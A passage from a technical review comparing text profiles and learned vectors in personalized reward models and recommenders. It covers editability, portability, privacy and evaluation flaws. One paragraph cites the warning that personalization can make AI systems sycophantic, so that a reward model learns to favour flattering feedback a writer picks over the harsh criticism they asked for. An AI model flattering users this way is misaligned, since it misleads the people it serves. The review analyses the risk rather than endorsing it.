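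Premier also shows that a user's vector can have little effect on a generator's output. It needed a training term that pushes different users' vectors to have different effects. Without this term, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.45, close to the result without personalization. Each vector contains 30,720 numbers, so small vector size doesn't explain the drop.

Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) make the case for words in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*. They argue that a fixed list of criteria, such as detail or fidelity to the prompt, can't cover everything people look for in a picture. Their reward model, PIGReward, writes new criteria for each user and each pair of images. These might concern realistic lighting for one user and the story a picture suggests for another. One model reads the user's past comparisons and explains each choice. A second model reads these explanations,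 proposes at least three criteria, scores both images on each one and adds up the scores.

The team tested it on three existing datasets and on PIGBench, their own collection of 75 user records. PIGBench participants ranked four images generated from one deliberately vague prompt. For each dataset, the first row of the table gives the best result from a model with no information about the user.

| Method | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
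|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model without user information | 59.9% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL with past choices | 61.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o with past choices | 46.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward | 63.8% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 84.9% |

PIGReward uses the same base model as the Qwen2-VL row, so its 30-point lead over that row on PIGBench shows how much it can help to train a model to use the user's choices. Training only the model that explains past choices gave 70.8% on PIGBench, and training only the one that scores images gave 58.5%. On Pick-a-Pic, either kind of training alone left accuracy at or below 50%. A good explanation apparently helps little if the scoring model can't use it, as Nam and colleagues also found with PLUS.

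PIGBench is small, though. The scores in the table are consistent with a test set of only 106 comparisons, which would give each score a standard error of roughly four or five points. PIGReward's lead there is too large to be explained by this error alone, but its size is uncertain. Its lead on Pick-a-Pic is smaller. Lee and colleagues note that users in that dataset show few distinctive differences, which fits PAL's success there with a single prototype.

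These results give little evidence on whether words or vectors capture subtle tastes better, because none of the baselines has a learned user vector. The models with fixed criteria apply them identically to everyone, so they would fail when users disagree even if their criteria covered every possible taste. A fairer test would compare PIGReward with a model that gives each user personal weights on the fixed criteria. If PIGReward still did better, this would support the claim that a small basis leaves out tastes that language can express.

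*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms. Its model, PAMELA, takes a text description of the user's demographics and also learns an ID vector for preferences that demographics don't explain. For a new user, it blends the vectors of training users who liked similar images. On 27 new users who rated AI-generated images, PAMELA predicted 66.3% of individual preferences correctly, compared with 64.3% for the best shared model. On average ratings, its lead was only 0.3 points. The larger gain on individuals suggests that the user information helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the vector's effect from the text's. PAMELA's training also included ratings from the same collection of images.

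### When training removes the subtle details

A summarizer can learn from its reward to leave subtle preferences out. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small LLM to summarize LinkedIn members' profiles, searches and job applications. A larger, frozen LLM read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job. In one version, the reward was simply 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In another, it was

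R = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer),

limited to values between −4 and 6.

The summaries trained with this log-probability reward focused on recent job-search activity, which made the judge more confident, and neglected other sources. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model ignored "subtler information that has only a marginal influence" on the log-probabilities. One example summary emphasized the member's consistent interest in cloud engineering and called their relevance to such jobs "extremely high", but left out the specific skills and target companies that the summary trained with the simpler reward had included.

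The team based this conclusion on reading the summaries, and the automatic evaluation supports it only in part. An LLM judge found that the summaries covered 80.1% of the input sources, almost the same as the 80.7% for the simpler reward, but rated them less accurate and much more repetitive.

PLUS also uses log-probabilities, but it may be less prone to this problem. Its reward is log p(correct answer) alone, which can't rise above zero. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% adds only 0.10 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.18. Under LinkedIn's formula, the same changes add 2.40 and 0.41. That formula therefore rewards a summarizer more for making easy predictions even more certain than for including a detail that would help with a close decision. PLUS's reward favours such details more, though a short length limit could still force the summarizer to omit them.

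Arora and colleagues also compared their summaries with a dense user embedding in LinkedIn's model for predicting engagement with jobs. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The existing system scored 0.743, and an untrained summary did not improve on that. The embedding reached 0.745, and the summary trained with the simple reward reached 0.769. However, the embedding entered the model only at its final layer. If that layer is linear, as the description suggests, the embedding adds the same amount to every job's score for a given member. It could help identify members who apply for more jobs overall, but it could not change how the model ranks jobs for any one member.

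## Reading, correcting and moving a user representation

Even if a text profile and a learned vector predicted a person's choices equally well, one reason to prefer the text would be that the person could read it and correct mistakes. Suppose Ben's profile includes "prefers concise answers". Ben can read this, but it accurately explains the reward model's scores only if it causes the model to favour concise responses. If he changes "concise" to "detailed", detailed responses should score higher and little else should change. The profile should also work if he takes it to another company's model.

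A profile can have any of these four properties without the others. For example, Ben may understand a sentence in his profile that has no effect on the reward model's scores, or be unable to interpret a number that changes them. Some profiles are readable but uninformative. One PLUS profile of a PRISM participant begins "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity". The participant could hardly tell from this which of two responses would score higher, or what to correct.

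### Whether the text explains the predictions

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether value profiles change predictions in the way their words suggest. For each item, the decoder predicted the rating under 100 different profiles, and the team selected the two profiles whose predictions differed most. They then gave Gemini the item, both profiles and both sets of predicted probabilities, and asked it to match each profile to its prediction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini was right 80.0% of the time on PRISM, 89.8% on the British opinion data, and between 91.7% and 96.3% on the other four datasets.

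The result is useful because freezing the encoder does not guarantee that predictions reflect the meaning of the text. The decoder could still learn accidental associations between Gemini's phrasing and people's ratings, and an outside reader could not match predictions that depended on them.

However, choosing the most divergent profiles made the task easier. A hundred profiles form 4,950 pairs, and the test used the pair with the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. If a response has a 90% chance of being picked under one profile and a 10% chance under the other, the divergence is 0.37 nats. For 60% and 50%, it is only 0.005. A user who edits one line will often cause a change this small, which the test did not cover. The judge was also a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the profiles, so people might do worse. PRISM,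 the only one of the six datasets with choices between chatbot responses, had the lowest score.

A profile of the wrong person would pass the matching test just as easily, so the test does not show whether a profile fits the person. Ryan and colleagues tested the fit of SynthesizeMe's personas using the one or two sentences in which PRISM participants had described what they most wanted from an AI system. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona was a strong match for the participant's own description. It rated 56.1% of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama as strong matches. When the team paired personas with random participants, the rate was still about 46% to 47%.

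The difference is statistically significant, but most of the matches evidently reflect wishes that many people share. Similarly, an automatic grouping of the Chatbot Arena personas put 93 under analytical depth and 82 under structured information, but only 8 under humour and playfulness. A persona can also match a person's own description without helping to predict that person's choices. In the earlier ablation, personas from the same Llama model improved its accuracy only when the prompt also contained past choices.

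### Moving a profile to another model

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether complete SynthesizeMe prompts, containing a persona and selected past choices, worked with models other than the one that built them. On PRISM, accuracy depended mainly on which model made the predictions. GPT-4o-mini did best and benefited even from prompts built by the smallest Llama. A developer could therefore build prompts with a cheap model and use them with an expensive one, or the reverse. With judges from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, though on PRISM the gains were only 0.5 to 2.8 points. Because the prompts include the user's actual choices, these results don't show how much the written persona contributed.

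PLUS provides a cleaner test, because Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only the profile. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6 to 21 points, depending on the type of conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 3.2 points both on conversations about values (from 75.5% to 78.7%) and on controversial ones (from 69.1% to 72.3%). With about 300 conversations of each type, this is a net gain of nine or ten correct predictions per type, which could be due to chance. For new users, the profiles made no difference to GPT-4.1's accuracy.

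The team also had both models write responses to new prompts from 308 PRISM participants who were not in the training data. GPT-4.1's responses written with the participant's profile beat its default responses 69% of the time, and GPT-4o's did so 72% of the time. The survey-based reward model mentioned earlier judged both comparisons, although it predicted new users' real choices poorly. The paper gives the number of prompts as two per participant in one place, which would be 616, and as 906 in another. With either number, the choice of judge is a bigger concern than sampling error.

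The profiles clearly changed what GPT-4o wrote. For a user who preferred practical suggestions to lengthy explanations, one response shrank from 166 words to 56. When another user asked whether Jesus was the son of God, the default response gave only the Christian belief, while the personalized one added Jewish, Muslim and secular views. If the judge favours balanced answers for everyone, it would prefer the broader answer regardless of whose profile was used. Repeating the comparison with profiles swapped between users would show how much of the 72% depended on matching each user with their own profile.

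PLUS profiles improved GPT-4o's accuracy, so they are not purely a private code between the summarizer and the reward model. But a profile could still combine sensible advice that any model can use with particular words that only the trained reward model has learned to interpret. Nam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o only with profiles from PRISM, which is the less relevant dataset because joint training added very little there, compared with about ten points on P-2.

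A paraphrase test on P-2 would be more informative. Another LLM would reword each profile without changing its meaning, and the trained reward model would repeat its predictions from the new text. A fall in accuracy would show that the model depended on the original wording. This would also matter for editing, because users who correct a profile won't know the summarizer's habitual phrases.

A learned vector cannot be moved to another model as a text profile can. Its numbers work only with the network they were trained with, so a developer who replaces the reward model must fit or compute every vector again. This is easy if the developer has kept each user's comparisons, but a user who wants to switch companies would have to take those comparisons along.

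### When an edit moves every score

The idea of an editable text profile comes largely from research on recommender systems. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes recommenders that rely solely on a short text about each user, so that no hidden representation can preserve an inference the user has deleted. "Scrutable" means that the text is short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. A longer profile would hold more information but take more effort to check, so the paper makes a length limit part of the definition. It illustrates how someone might edit a list of film tastes to get better suggestions, but does not test this with users.

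*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos et al., 2024) uses an LLM to write a profile from a person's reviews and a second model to predict how the person would rate an item. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) confirmed that the predictions were competitive and then tested the effect of editing a profile.

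They started with a profile of someone who liked romantic comedies. One edit added action scenes and thrillers, and another replaced the whole profile with a taste for crime and mystery. The model then rated 330 films, 110 from each genre. The table shows the average changes from the original profile:

| Films | Rating, action added | Places gained, action added | Rating, changed to crime | Places gained, changed to crime |
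|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.186 | −1.9 | +0.059 | 0.0 |
| Action | +0.195 | +1.3 | +0.066 | −3.9 |
| Crime | +0.204 | +0.6 | +0.086 | +3.9 |

Both edits raised the ratings of all three genres by almost the same amount, and none of the differences between genres was statistically significant. After the change to crime, the share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%. The edits did alter the model's internal activations. When Mamie and van den Bergh pushed those activations much further towards crime, a simple classifier applied to them predicted with certainty that the user liked crime films, but the films' average rank changed by at most 0.2 places.

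The cause appears to be the training objective. Every training example was an item the user had chosen to watch and review, so the model was never trained on poor matches between users and items. It could predict most ratings by learning how generously each user rated and how good each item was. In a test with one film the user had reviewed and 99 they had not, the model ranked the reviewed film no better than chance when given film descriptions. A conventional recommender trained to rank items placed the reviewed film above 81% of the others, so the data did contain information about personal taste.

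A reward model trained on comparisons should avoid this failure, because a user's general generosity cancels out of the difference between two scores. But if most choices depend on qualities that everyone values, the profile may still have almost no effect after training, so developers need to test edits to the profile directly.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this. An LLM adds or removes one attribute at a time, and the test measures how the share of top recommendations with that attribute changes. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to add "likes humour" to a profile and measure the change in score gaps between funny and serious responses. The test should also include pairs that differ only in length, where the edit should have little effect. Simulated edits can cover a wide range of cases, such as the large corrections,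 small corrections and instructions tested in *TEARS* (2024). But Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, still consider it unclear whether current text-based recommenders follow such edits, especially when someone wants to avoid certain content.

### Weights that people can adjust

Numbers can also be readable if each one has a name. In the earlier example, Ben has a weight of −0.4 on detail and 1.0 on directness, and the model predicts a 29% chance that he will prefer the detailed response. If he sets the weight on detail to zero, the probability rises to σ(−0.5), or 38%. In general, changing the weight on feature k by δ changes the score gap between two responses by

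δ × (φ_k(a) − φ_k(b)).

The effect of changing a named weight is exact and easy to calculate before Ben commits to it, while the effect of changing a sentence depends on what the reward model has learned. Named weights therefore allow more precise changes than text, and a developer could present them as sliders.

Some recommender systems already let users edit their profiles or histories. Radlinski and colleagues describe an earlier design by Balog and colleagues that stored weights on pairs of film tags and turned them into sentences of the form "You don't like [tag1] unless [tag2]". Users could remove parts of these sentences but could not write their own. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) describes LACE, which lets users select or deselect named concepts in their profile, and IFRQE, which lets them delete or change past interactions. Users could also change an inferred embedding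 by deleting an unrepresentative choice, because the encoder can compute a new vector from the remaining choices. This would give them some control over the vector, but they still could not read it.

The features in LoRe and PReF have no names. Developers could name them by examining which responses score highly on each feature, but a name might be misleading. A feature labelled "honesty" might mostly reward hedging, and a user who turned it up would get more hedging. Starting from a fixed list of features makes the names more reliable, but then a user can adjust only the qualities on the list, which is unlikely to cover niche interests such as beekeeping.

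### Corrections by real users

The best evidence on real corrections comes from *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recommender that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. An LLM infers users' interests from their recent activity, and the system displays some of them as short labels. Users can remove labels or add new ones. When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate.

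The edits also affected what people saw. Users who declared new interests were shown a matching video later the same day for 79.6% of those interests, on average. In a randomized experiment, switching off all the components that act on declared interests reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so many of the interests would have received a matching video anyway. Searching for matching videos contributed 13.7 points, reserving places near the top of the feed 11.1, and raising the ranking scores of matching videos 8.7. When users removed an interest, the standard filter only partly prevented it from reappearing. Adding a step that demoted similar content reduced reappearances by a further 11.8%.

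These edits worked because Meta built separate mechanisms to carry them out, including reserved places and a special search. A reward model that only receives an edited profile has neither, so the edit's effect depends on how the model learned to use the text. CLEAR also stores users' corrections separately from the inferred interests and gives them priority. A personalized reward model would need a similar rule, because otherwise a summarizer that rewrites the profile after every few choices could undo the user's correction.

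The two reward-modelling teams that discuss editing in most detail have not tested it with users. Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their PLUS profiles and letting them change or delete information. Sorensen and colleagues imagine the same for value profiles and leave to future work whether people feel well represented. A simple first experiment could test editing without training another model. Users would correct their profiles and then make new choices, and the reward model would predict each choice once with the original profile and once with the corrected one. The difference in accuracy would show whether the corrections helped.

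### Privacy

Anyone with access to a text profile can read it. An LLM may infer from a few conversations that someone is religious, ill or politically conservative, and state this in words that an employee, a hacker or another company that receives the profile will understand. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want their underlying values exposed, and suggest letting them create their own profiles and choose what to reveal. They also see their clusters as a possible safeguard, since a profile shared by many people reveals less about each of them.

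A vector hides such inferences from casual readers, but also from the user, who can't object to a conclusion they don't know about. It offers little protection against the company that holds it. The company could find out someone's view on abortion by having the reward model score two answers that argue opposite sides, using that person's vector, and comparing the scores. Nam and colleagues treat privacy as a problem for every method that keeps information about users, and recommend removing sensitive information before training.

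Sensitive information is easier to find in text than in a learned vector. CLEAR labels the sensitivity of each distinct interest once and reuses the label for every user who has that interest, which would be impossible if the interests were stored as unnamed numbers. The survey *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) notes that editable profiles could in principle help people protect their privacy, but deleting one sentence may not be enough. "Prefers answers consistent with church teaching" reveals almost as much as "is Catholic", and if the system keeps the original conversations, the LLM can infer the deleted information again.

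### When people's words and choices disagree

A user's edit can contradict their behaviour without either being a mistake. Ben may pick short answers because he is usually in a hurry, but ask for longer ones because he wants to learn more. Text can express what a person wants in future as well as what they did in the past, which Radlinski and colleagues count as an advantage. A vector fitted to Ben's choices represents only his habit until he starts choosing differently.

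CLEAR provides evidence that the two often diverge. Of the displayed interests that users rejected, 41% reflected content they had watched without being personally interested, and 29% reflected interests that had passed. The system had usually observed their behaviour correctly but drawn a conclusion they didn't endorse. Users also liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but spent 10% less time on each one and skipped them slightly more often. The comparison wasn't randomized, so differences between the videos may explain part of the pattern. Still, a system trained on viewing time and one trained on likes could draw opposite conclusions about whether to follow people's stated interests.

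Survey answers have a different weakness in that they don't force people to make trade-offs. One PRISM participant rated all eight qualities of an AI system at 87 or higher out of 100, so the ratings can't predict whether the participant will pick a more creative response over a more factual one. Choices reveal such priorities, but they also reveal people's weaknesses. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could make AI systems more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. If a writer asks for harsh criticism but repeatedly picks flattering feedback, a reward model that accurately predicts those choices will favour flattery. A readable profile would at least let the writer notice the sentence "prefers encouraging feedback" and change it.

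Pairwise accuracy would count that change as a mistake as long as the writer kept picking flattery. Developers therefore need to know why someone made an edit. If the edit corrects a wrong inference from the person's choices, the new profile should predict later choices better. If the person wants the system to stop following a habit, a better test is to ask them some weeks later whether they are satisfied with the responses and still want the edit. In the meantime, the system could keep the stated and inferred preferences as separate, labelled entries, so the user can see where they conflict and decide which the reward model should follow.

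## Designs that combine text and vectors

A system can combine a text profile that people can read and correct with a vector learned from their choices. Five published designs do this, but only P-GenRM tests its design as a reward model on real people's pairwise comparisons. Of the others, P-RLHF trains the LLM that writes the responses, a small ranking model by Ma and colleagues picks the best of several finished responses, and BLUE and TEARS are recommender systems.

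### Text and an ID vector as separate inputs

P-RLHF, the design in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, places two things in front of each prompt: the user's ID vector and any written information about the user. In one version, the ID vector of user i is

e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where e_0 is the generic vector that all users share and o_i is a personal offset. In another version, each ID vector is a blend of K shared vectors, much like PAL's prototypes.

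For an unknown user, the LLM receives the generic vector e_0 and the user's text, if there is any. Training prepares the LLM for this combination because the part of the loss that uses e_0 keeps the user's text in the input.

On PRISM, P-RLHF was compared with an LLM trained with ordinary DPO, which received the same text but had no user vectors. GPT-4o played the participants and judged 76 pairs of responses. The three versions of P-RLHF won or tied against this baseline 62% to 66% of the time. Removing the text from the version with ten shared vectors lowered its win-or-tie rate from 61.8% to 51.3%, a difference of eight responses. On a sample of 256 responses, the version without text reached 65.4%, so the drop on the smaller sample may have been due to chance.

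These percentages also overstate P-RLHF's lead. A tie counts as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 participants were new users, for whom P-RLHF had only their text and the generic vector, so individual vectors cannot explain any advantage with those ten.

A simulated test compared vectors with text more directly. Each of six users had one preference, such as concise or friendly responses. P-RLHF learned the preferences from comparisons alone, while a baseline LLM received the user's true preference in its prompt. P-RLHF's responses beat the baseline's 70% of the time on average, with a range of 48% to 90%. But the baseline had no training on the comparisons, so the gap reflects preference training as well as the vectors.

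### A vector computed from the profile

The ranking model of Ma and colleagues stores only a text profile for each user. An LLM converts the question, the user's profile and a candidate response into three vectors of 3,584 numbers each, taken from its final internal state. A small network with 2.8 million parameters then computes a score from the three vectors. A new user needs only a profile, and editing the profile produces a new vector immediately.

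The network needs hidden layers so that the profile can affect the ranking by changing how much each property of a response counts. A purely linear model would have the same weakness as LinkedIn's final layer. For training, the LLM writes 64 candidates per prompt, and the network learns to predict which are closest in wording to the text the user wrote.

On all nine datasets, the network chose better responses than four general reward models with seven or eight billion parameters, which also read the profile, improving ROUGE-L by 0.010 to 0.048. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same kind of data beat a 30-million-parameter version of the network by 0.004 to 0.026, but took about 10,000 times as long to score responses. The network evidently learns much about what users write, but little of this seems specific to individual users, since swapping users' information in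 the earlier XRec test barely affected its choices.

### A profile trained through the vector it produces

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents BLUE, a design that trains an LLM to write profiles that become useful vectors. The LLM, which has one billion parameters, reads the items a person has reviewed and writes several candidate profiles. A frozen embedding model converts each profile and each item description into a vector. The system ranks items higher when their vectors are closer to the user's.

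A profile earns an embedding-space reward if its vector is close to the item the person reviewed next and far from other items. It also has to be closer to that item than other users' vectors are. If there is only one competing item, the part of the reward that compares items is

log σ((s⁺ − s⁻) / τ),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the similarities of the user's vector to the correct and the competing item, and τ sets how sharply the reward responds to differences. With τ = 0.1, a vague profile with similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 earns −0.47, while a more specific one with 0.65 and 0.45 earns −0.13. PLUS's reward has the same form, with reward-model scores in place of similarities. If developers replaced the items with a chosen and a rejected response, BLUE could train profiles for a reward model.

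BLUE computes this reward once from the profile alone and once from the profile plus the ten most recent items. It then adds a text-space reward, for which the LLM reads only the profile and answers a multiple-choice question about the next item. This reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on clothing reviews and also tested it on books and on Google reviews of local places. The first three result columns show how often the correct item ranked in the top ten of 100. The last three show how often a larger LLM, given the same information, picked the next item in a multiple-choice question.

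| Information about the user | Clothing, top ten | Books, top ten | Google, top ten | Clothing, questions | Books, questions | Google, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recent items | 16.8% | 21.5% | 34.2% | 43.0% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| BLUE profile | 26.6% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 43.2% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| Items and untrained profile | 25.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Items and BLUE profile | 30.6% | 51.6% | 43.6% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 51.0% |
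| The same, trained without embedding reward | 25.2% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 50.1% | 61.9% | 40.5% |
| The same, trained without text reward | 30.0% | 51.6% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 63.3% | 48.4% |

Profiles trained without the embedding reward rank items about as well as untrained ones. Removing the text reward hardly affects the rankings but lowers accuracy on the questions by three to five points. Removing the embedding reward lowers this accuracy even more, perhaps because that reward can distinguish between profiles that all lead to the right answer or all lead to the wrong one.

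One reason for caution is that all three top-ten figures without the embedding reward match, to the third decimal, those of a rival profile writer trained on an AI judge's feedback. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to produce such closely matching figures.

Conventional recommenders, which learn a vector directly from the sequence of items, did better than BLUE when the team trained and tested every method on the same kind of product or place. The best of them put the correct item in the top ten 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for BLUE with a trained embedding model. When the team trained the methods on clothing and tested them on Google reviews without retraining, BLUE scored 48.4% and the best conventional recommender 34.0%. The text seems to help most when the system has to apply information about a person to a kind of product or place it wasn't trained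 on.

### Personas for the individual, vectors for finding similar people

*P-GenRM* describes a reward model that writes an evaluation before it gives a score. It reads three of the user's past comparisons, any stated preferences, the current prompt and the responses. It then writes a persona, derives weighted criteria from it, and scores each response on them. Because it does this separately for each prompt, the criteria can change with the subject. In an example for one PRISM participant, the model gave creativity a weight of 10 out of 100 for a request for music. For a question about moral responsibility, it gave 15 to philosophical engagement, which was not among the criteria for music.

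Training starts with filtered evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gives the model 1 point for scoring the user's chosen response higher and up to 0.5 points for covering the user's stated preferences, as judged by another LLM. A final stage adds more of the hardest comparisons.

Vectors come in when the system looks for people with similar tastes. An embedding model converts the written preference analyses into vectors and groups them around 50 prototypes. Further training adjusts each prototype so that it helps to predict its members' choices. For a new user, the system finds the nearest prototype and selects the most similar people in that group. P-GenRM then scores the responses according to these people's preferences as well. If it produces m evaluations for the user and n for similar people, the final score is

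(average of the user's m scores) + (average of the n similar people's scores).

The two averages have equal weight. If response a scores one point higher than b in the user's own evaluations, but b scores 1.5 points higher than a in those of similar people, b gets the higher combined score.

The table gives pairwise accuracy on PersonalRewardBench for the eight-billion-parameter model. Standard errors are up to 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.9 on PRISM.

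| User's own evaluations | Similar people's evaluations | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 4 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Removing the user's own evaluations from the best combination lowers accuracy by nine to ten points. Removing what it borrows from similar people lowers accuracy by only two points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM, and most of this loss disappears if the model evaluates the responses 32 times for the user instead of 16. Borrowing from similar people therefore mainly saves computation. Borrowing from too many people lowers accuracy.

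The paper's own test makes the prototypes look more useful than a fairer comparison does. It compares eight personal evaluations and four borrowed ones with a baseline that is labelled as having no prototypes but also has only one evaluation. With eight personal evaluations as the baseline, the gain on Chatbot Arena falls from 1.6 points to 0.7.

Even with a single evaluation, P-GenRM also beats the shared reward model, which scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. Most personalized reward models have done less well on real choices. But the shared model gives a score without writing an evaluation first and was not trained on o3's examples, so information about the user may not account for the whole lead. A generative reward model with the same training but no information about the user would be a better baseline.

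The effect of adding past comparisons is also hard to explain. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one comparison, the model was seven points less accurate than the shared model, which is surprising because it could still learn the tastes that most users share. A swap test could show whether the jump at three comparisons comes from learning about the individual.

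The team also used P-GenRM to train an eight-billion-parameter LLM. Three LLM judges rated how well its responses suited each user, and its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored 3.16. The comparison included no LLM trained with a shared reward model, so the improvement may partly reflect better responses in general.

### An adjustable mix of summary and vector

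*TEARS* recommends films and books using a vector that the user can shift towards or away from a written summary. An LLM writes a summary of up to about 200 words from at most 50 of the user's ratings. One encoder converts the summary into a vector z_s, and another converts the ratings into a vector z_r. The system combines them as

z = α z_s + (1 − α) z_r,

and a shared network turns z into recommendations. With α = 1, only the summary counts, and with α = 0, only the ratings do. Training uses α = 0.5, but the user or the developer can change α afterwards without retraining.

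Averaging the two vectors makes sense only if similar positions mean similar tastes in both. Each encoder outputs a bell-shaped distribution, and training penalizes the distance between the two. In each dimension the penalty is

(μ_s − μ_r)² + (σ_s − σ_r)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distribution. It is zero when both encoders place the user in the same position with the same uncertainty.

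The table shows the quality of the top 20 recommendations, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rating encoder is RecVAE, a standard recommender, and Llama 3.1 wrote the summaries for the combined model.

| User representation | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings vector only | 0.264 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| Summary only, trained without a ratings vector | 0.249–0.253 | 0.479–0.491 | 0.151–0.153 |
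| Summary only (α = 1), trained with a ratings vector | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| Genre counts and ratings vector | 0.266 | 0.542 | 0.176 |
| Summary and ratings vector, best α | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.179 |

Removing the ratings vector hurts performance most on Netflix and Goodbooks, while removing the summary hurts it most on MovieLens. On Netflix, the summary adds almost nothing beyond a count of how often the user liked each genre. Training with the ratings vector also improves the recommendations the system makes from the summary alone. A text-based system may therefore benefit from training with vectors even if it doesn't use them afterwards.

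### A profile that comparisons correct

A reward basis allows a simpler combination, in which a profile sets the user's initial weights and later choices correct them. With a basis such as PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, this residual design would split the user's weights on the shared scoring functions φ into two parts:

r(x,y) = (w_p + δ) · φ(x,y).

A small network predicts the user's weights, w_p, from the profile, and the user's comparisons determine the correction δ. Developers could train the network on people who have both a profile and many comparisons. For each user, the system would then choose δ to minimize the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus |δ|² / (2s²), a penalty that keeps the correction small. Here s is the typical distance between people's true weights and the weights predicted from their profiles. P-RLHF's offsets are similar, but they are all added to the same generic vector.

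Suppose Ben's profile says only that he likes direct answers, and the network converts this into weights of 0 on detail and 1.0 on directness. The profile omits his dislike of detail, which has a true weight of −0.4. Response a is one unit more detailed than b and half a unit less direct. The profile's weights give a score gap of −0.5, so the model predicts a 38% chance that Ben will prefer a, while the true probability is 29%.

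Ben now picks b. If s is 0.5, the best correction is −0.09 on detail and +0.04 on directness, which lowers the predicted probability for a from 38% to 35%. Without the profile, the model would have started at 50% and moved to 46%. One choice changes the prediction only slightly in either case, so most of the early benefit comes from the text profile.

Suppose instead that Ben has made 48 choices between responses that differ by one unit in detail and are equally direct. By the earlier approximation, the initial weights count for as much as 16 comparisons. The estimated weight on detail is then −0.4 × 48/64 = −0.3 on average, and the predicted probability for a is 31%. The correction now accounts for most of the preference missing from the profile. Developers can also treat a large correction as a sign that the text needs rewriting.

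### When the vector overrides an edit

The same correction can cancel an edit Ben makes to his profile. Suppose he adds that he would like some detail, and the network raises the profile's weight on detail from 0 to 0.3. If the system keeps the old correction of −0.3, the total weight is zero, so detail doesn't affect the reward even though Ben has just asked for it.

The result is worse if the system refits the correction to his old choices. The new total is on average

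(16 × 0.3 − 48 × 0.4) / 64 = −0.225,

compared with −0.3 before the edit. Only a quarter of the change survives. After n choices of this kind, the surviving share is 16/(16 + n), so the longer someone has used the system, the less their edits matter. Radlinski and colleagues proposed relying solely on text to avoid this problem.

Editing the text profile may have little effect in any design that also keeps a separate record of behaviour. In P-RLHF, an edit changes the text but not the user's ID vector. That vector may already explain the user's recorded choices, in which case training does little to make the LLM rely on the text. The ranking model of Ma and colleagues avoids the problem by computing its user vector only from the profile. BLUE can do this too, but its more accurate version also uses the last ten items, which an edit leaves unchanged. P-GenRM still uses the user's past comparisons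 after an edit, and the scores it takes from similar people could also outweigh the user's own.

TEARS addresses this by letting users raise α. An edit to the summary moves the combined vector α times as far as it moves the summary's vector, so it has its full effect at α = 1. In one test, GPT-4 rewrote summaries to swap each user's favourite and least favourite genres. The recommendations changed more as α rose, but they also changed at lower values. In another test, GPT-4 replaced one sentence of the summary with a description of the plot or themes of a film or book that the system had ranked between 100th and 500th. With α = 1, the item typically rose by tens of places.

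The effect of training with a ratings vector on control depended on the recommender. The version built on MacridVAE responded more strongly to the genre swaps than the model trained on summaries alone, but the version built on Multi-VAE was the hardest to control. Setting α = 1 also lowers ranking quality, from 0.544 to 0.509 on Netflix and from 0.179 to 0.160 on Goodbooks in the table above. Raising α reduces the influence of everything the vector encodes, including preferences the user did not want to change. These tests used simulated edits in a recommender system, so they don't show how well the approach would work in a reward model.

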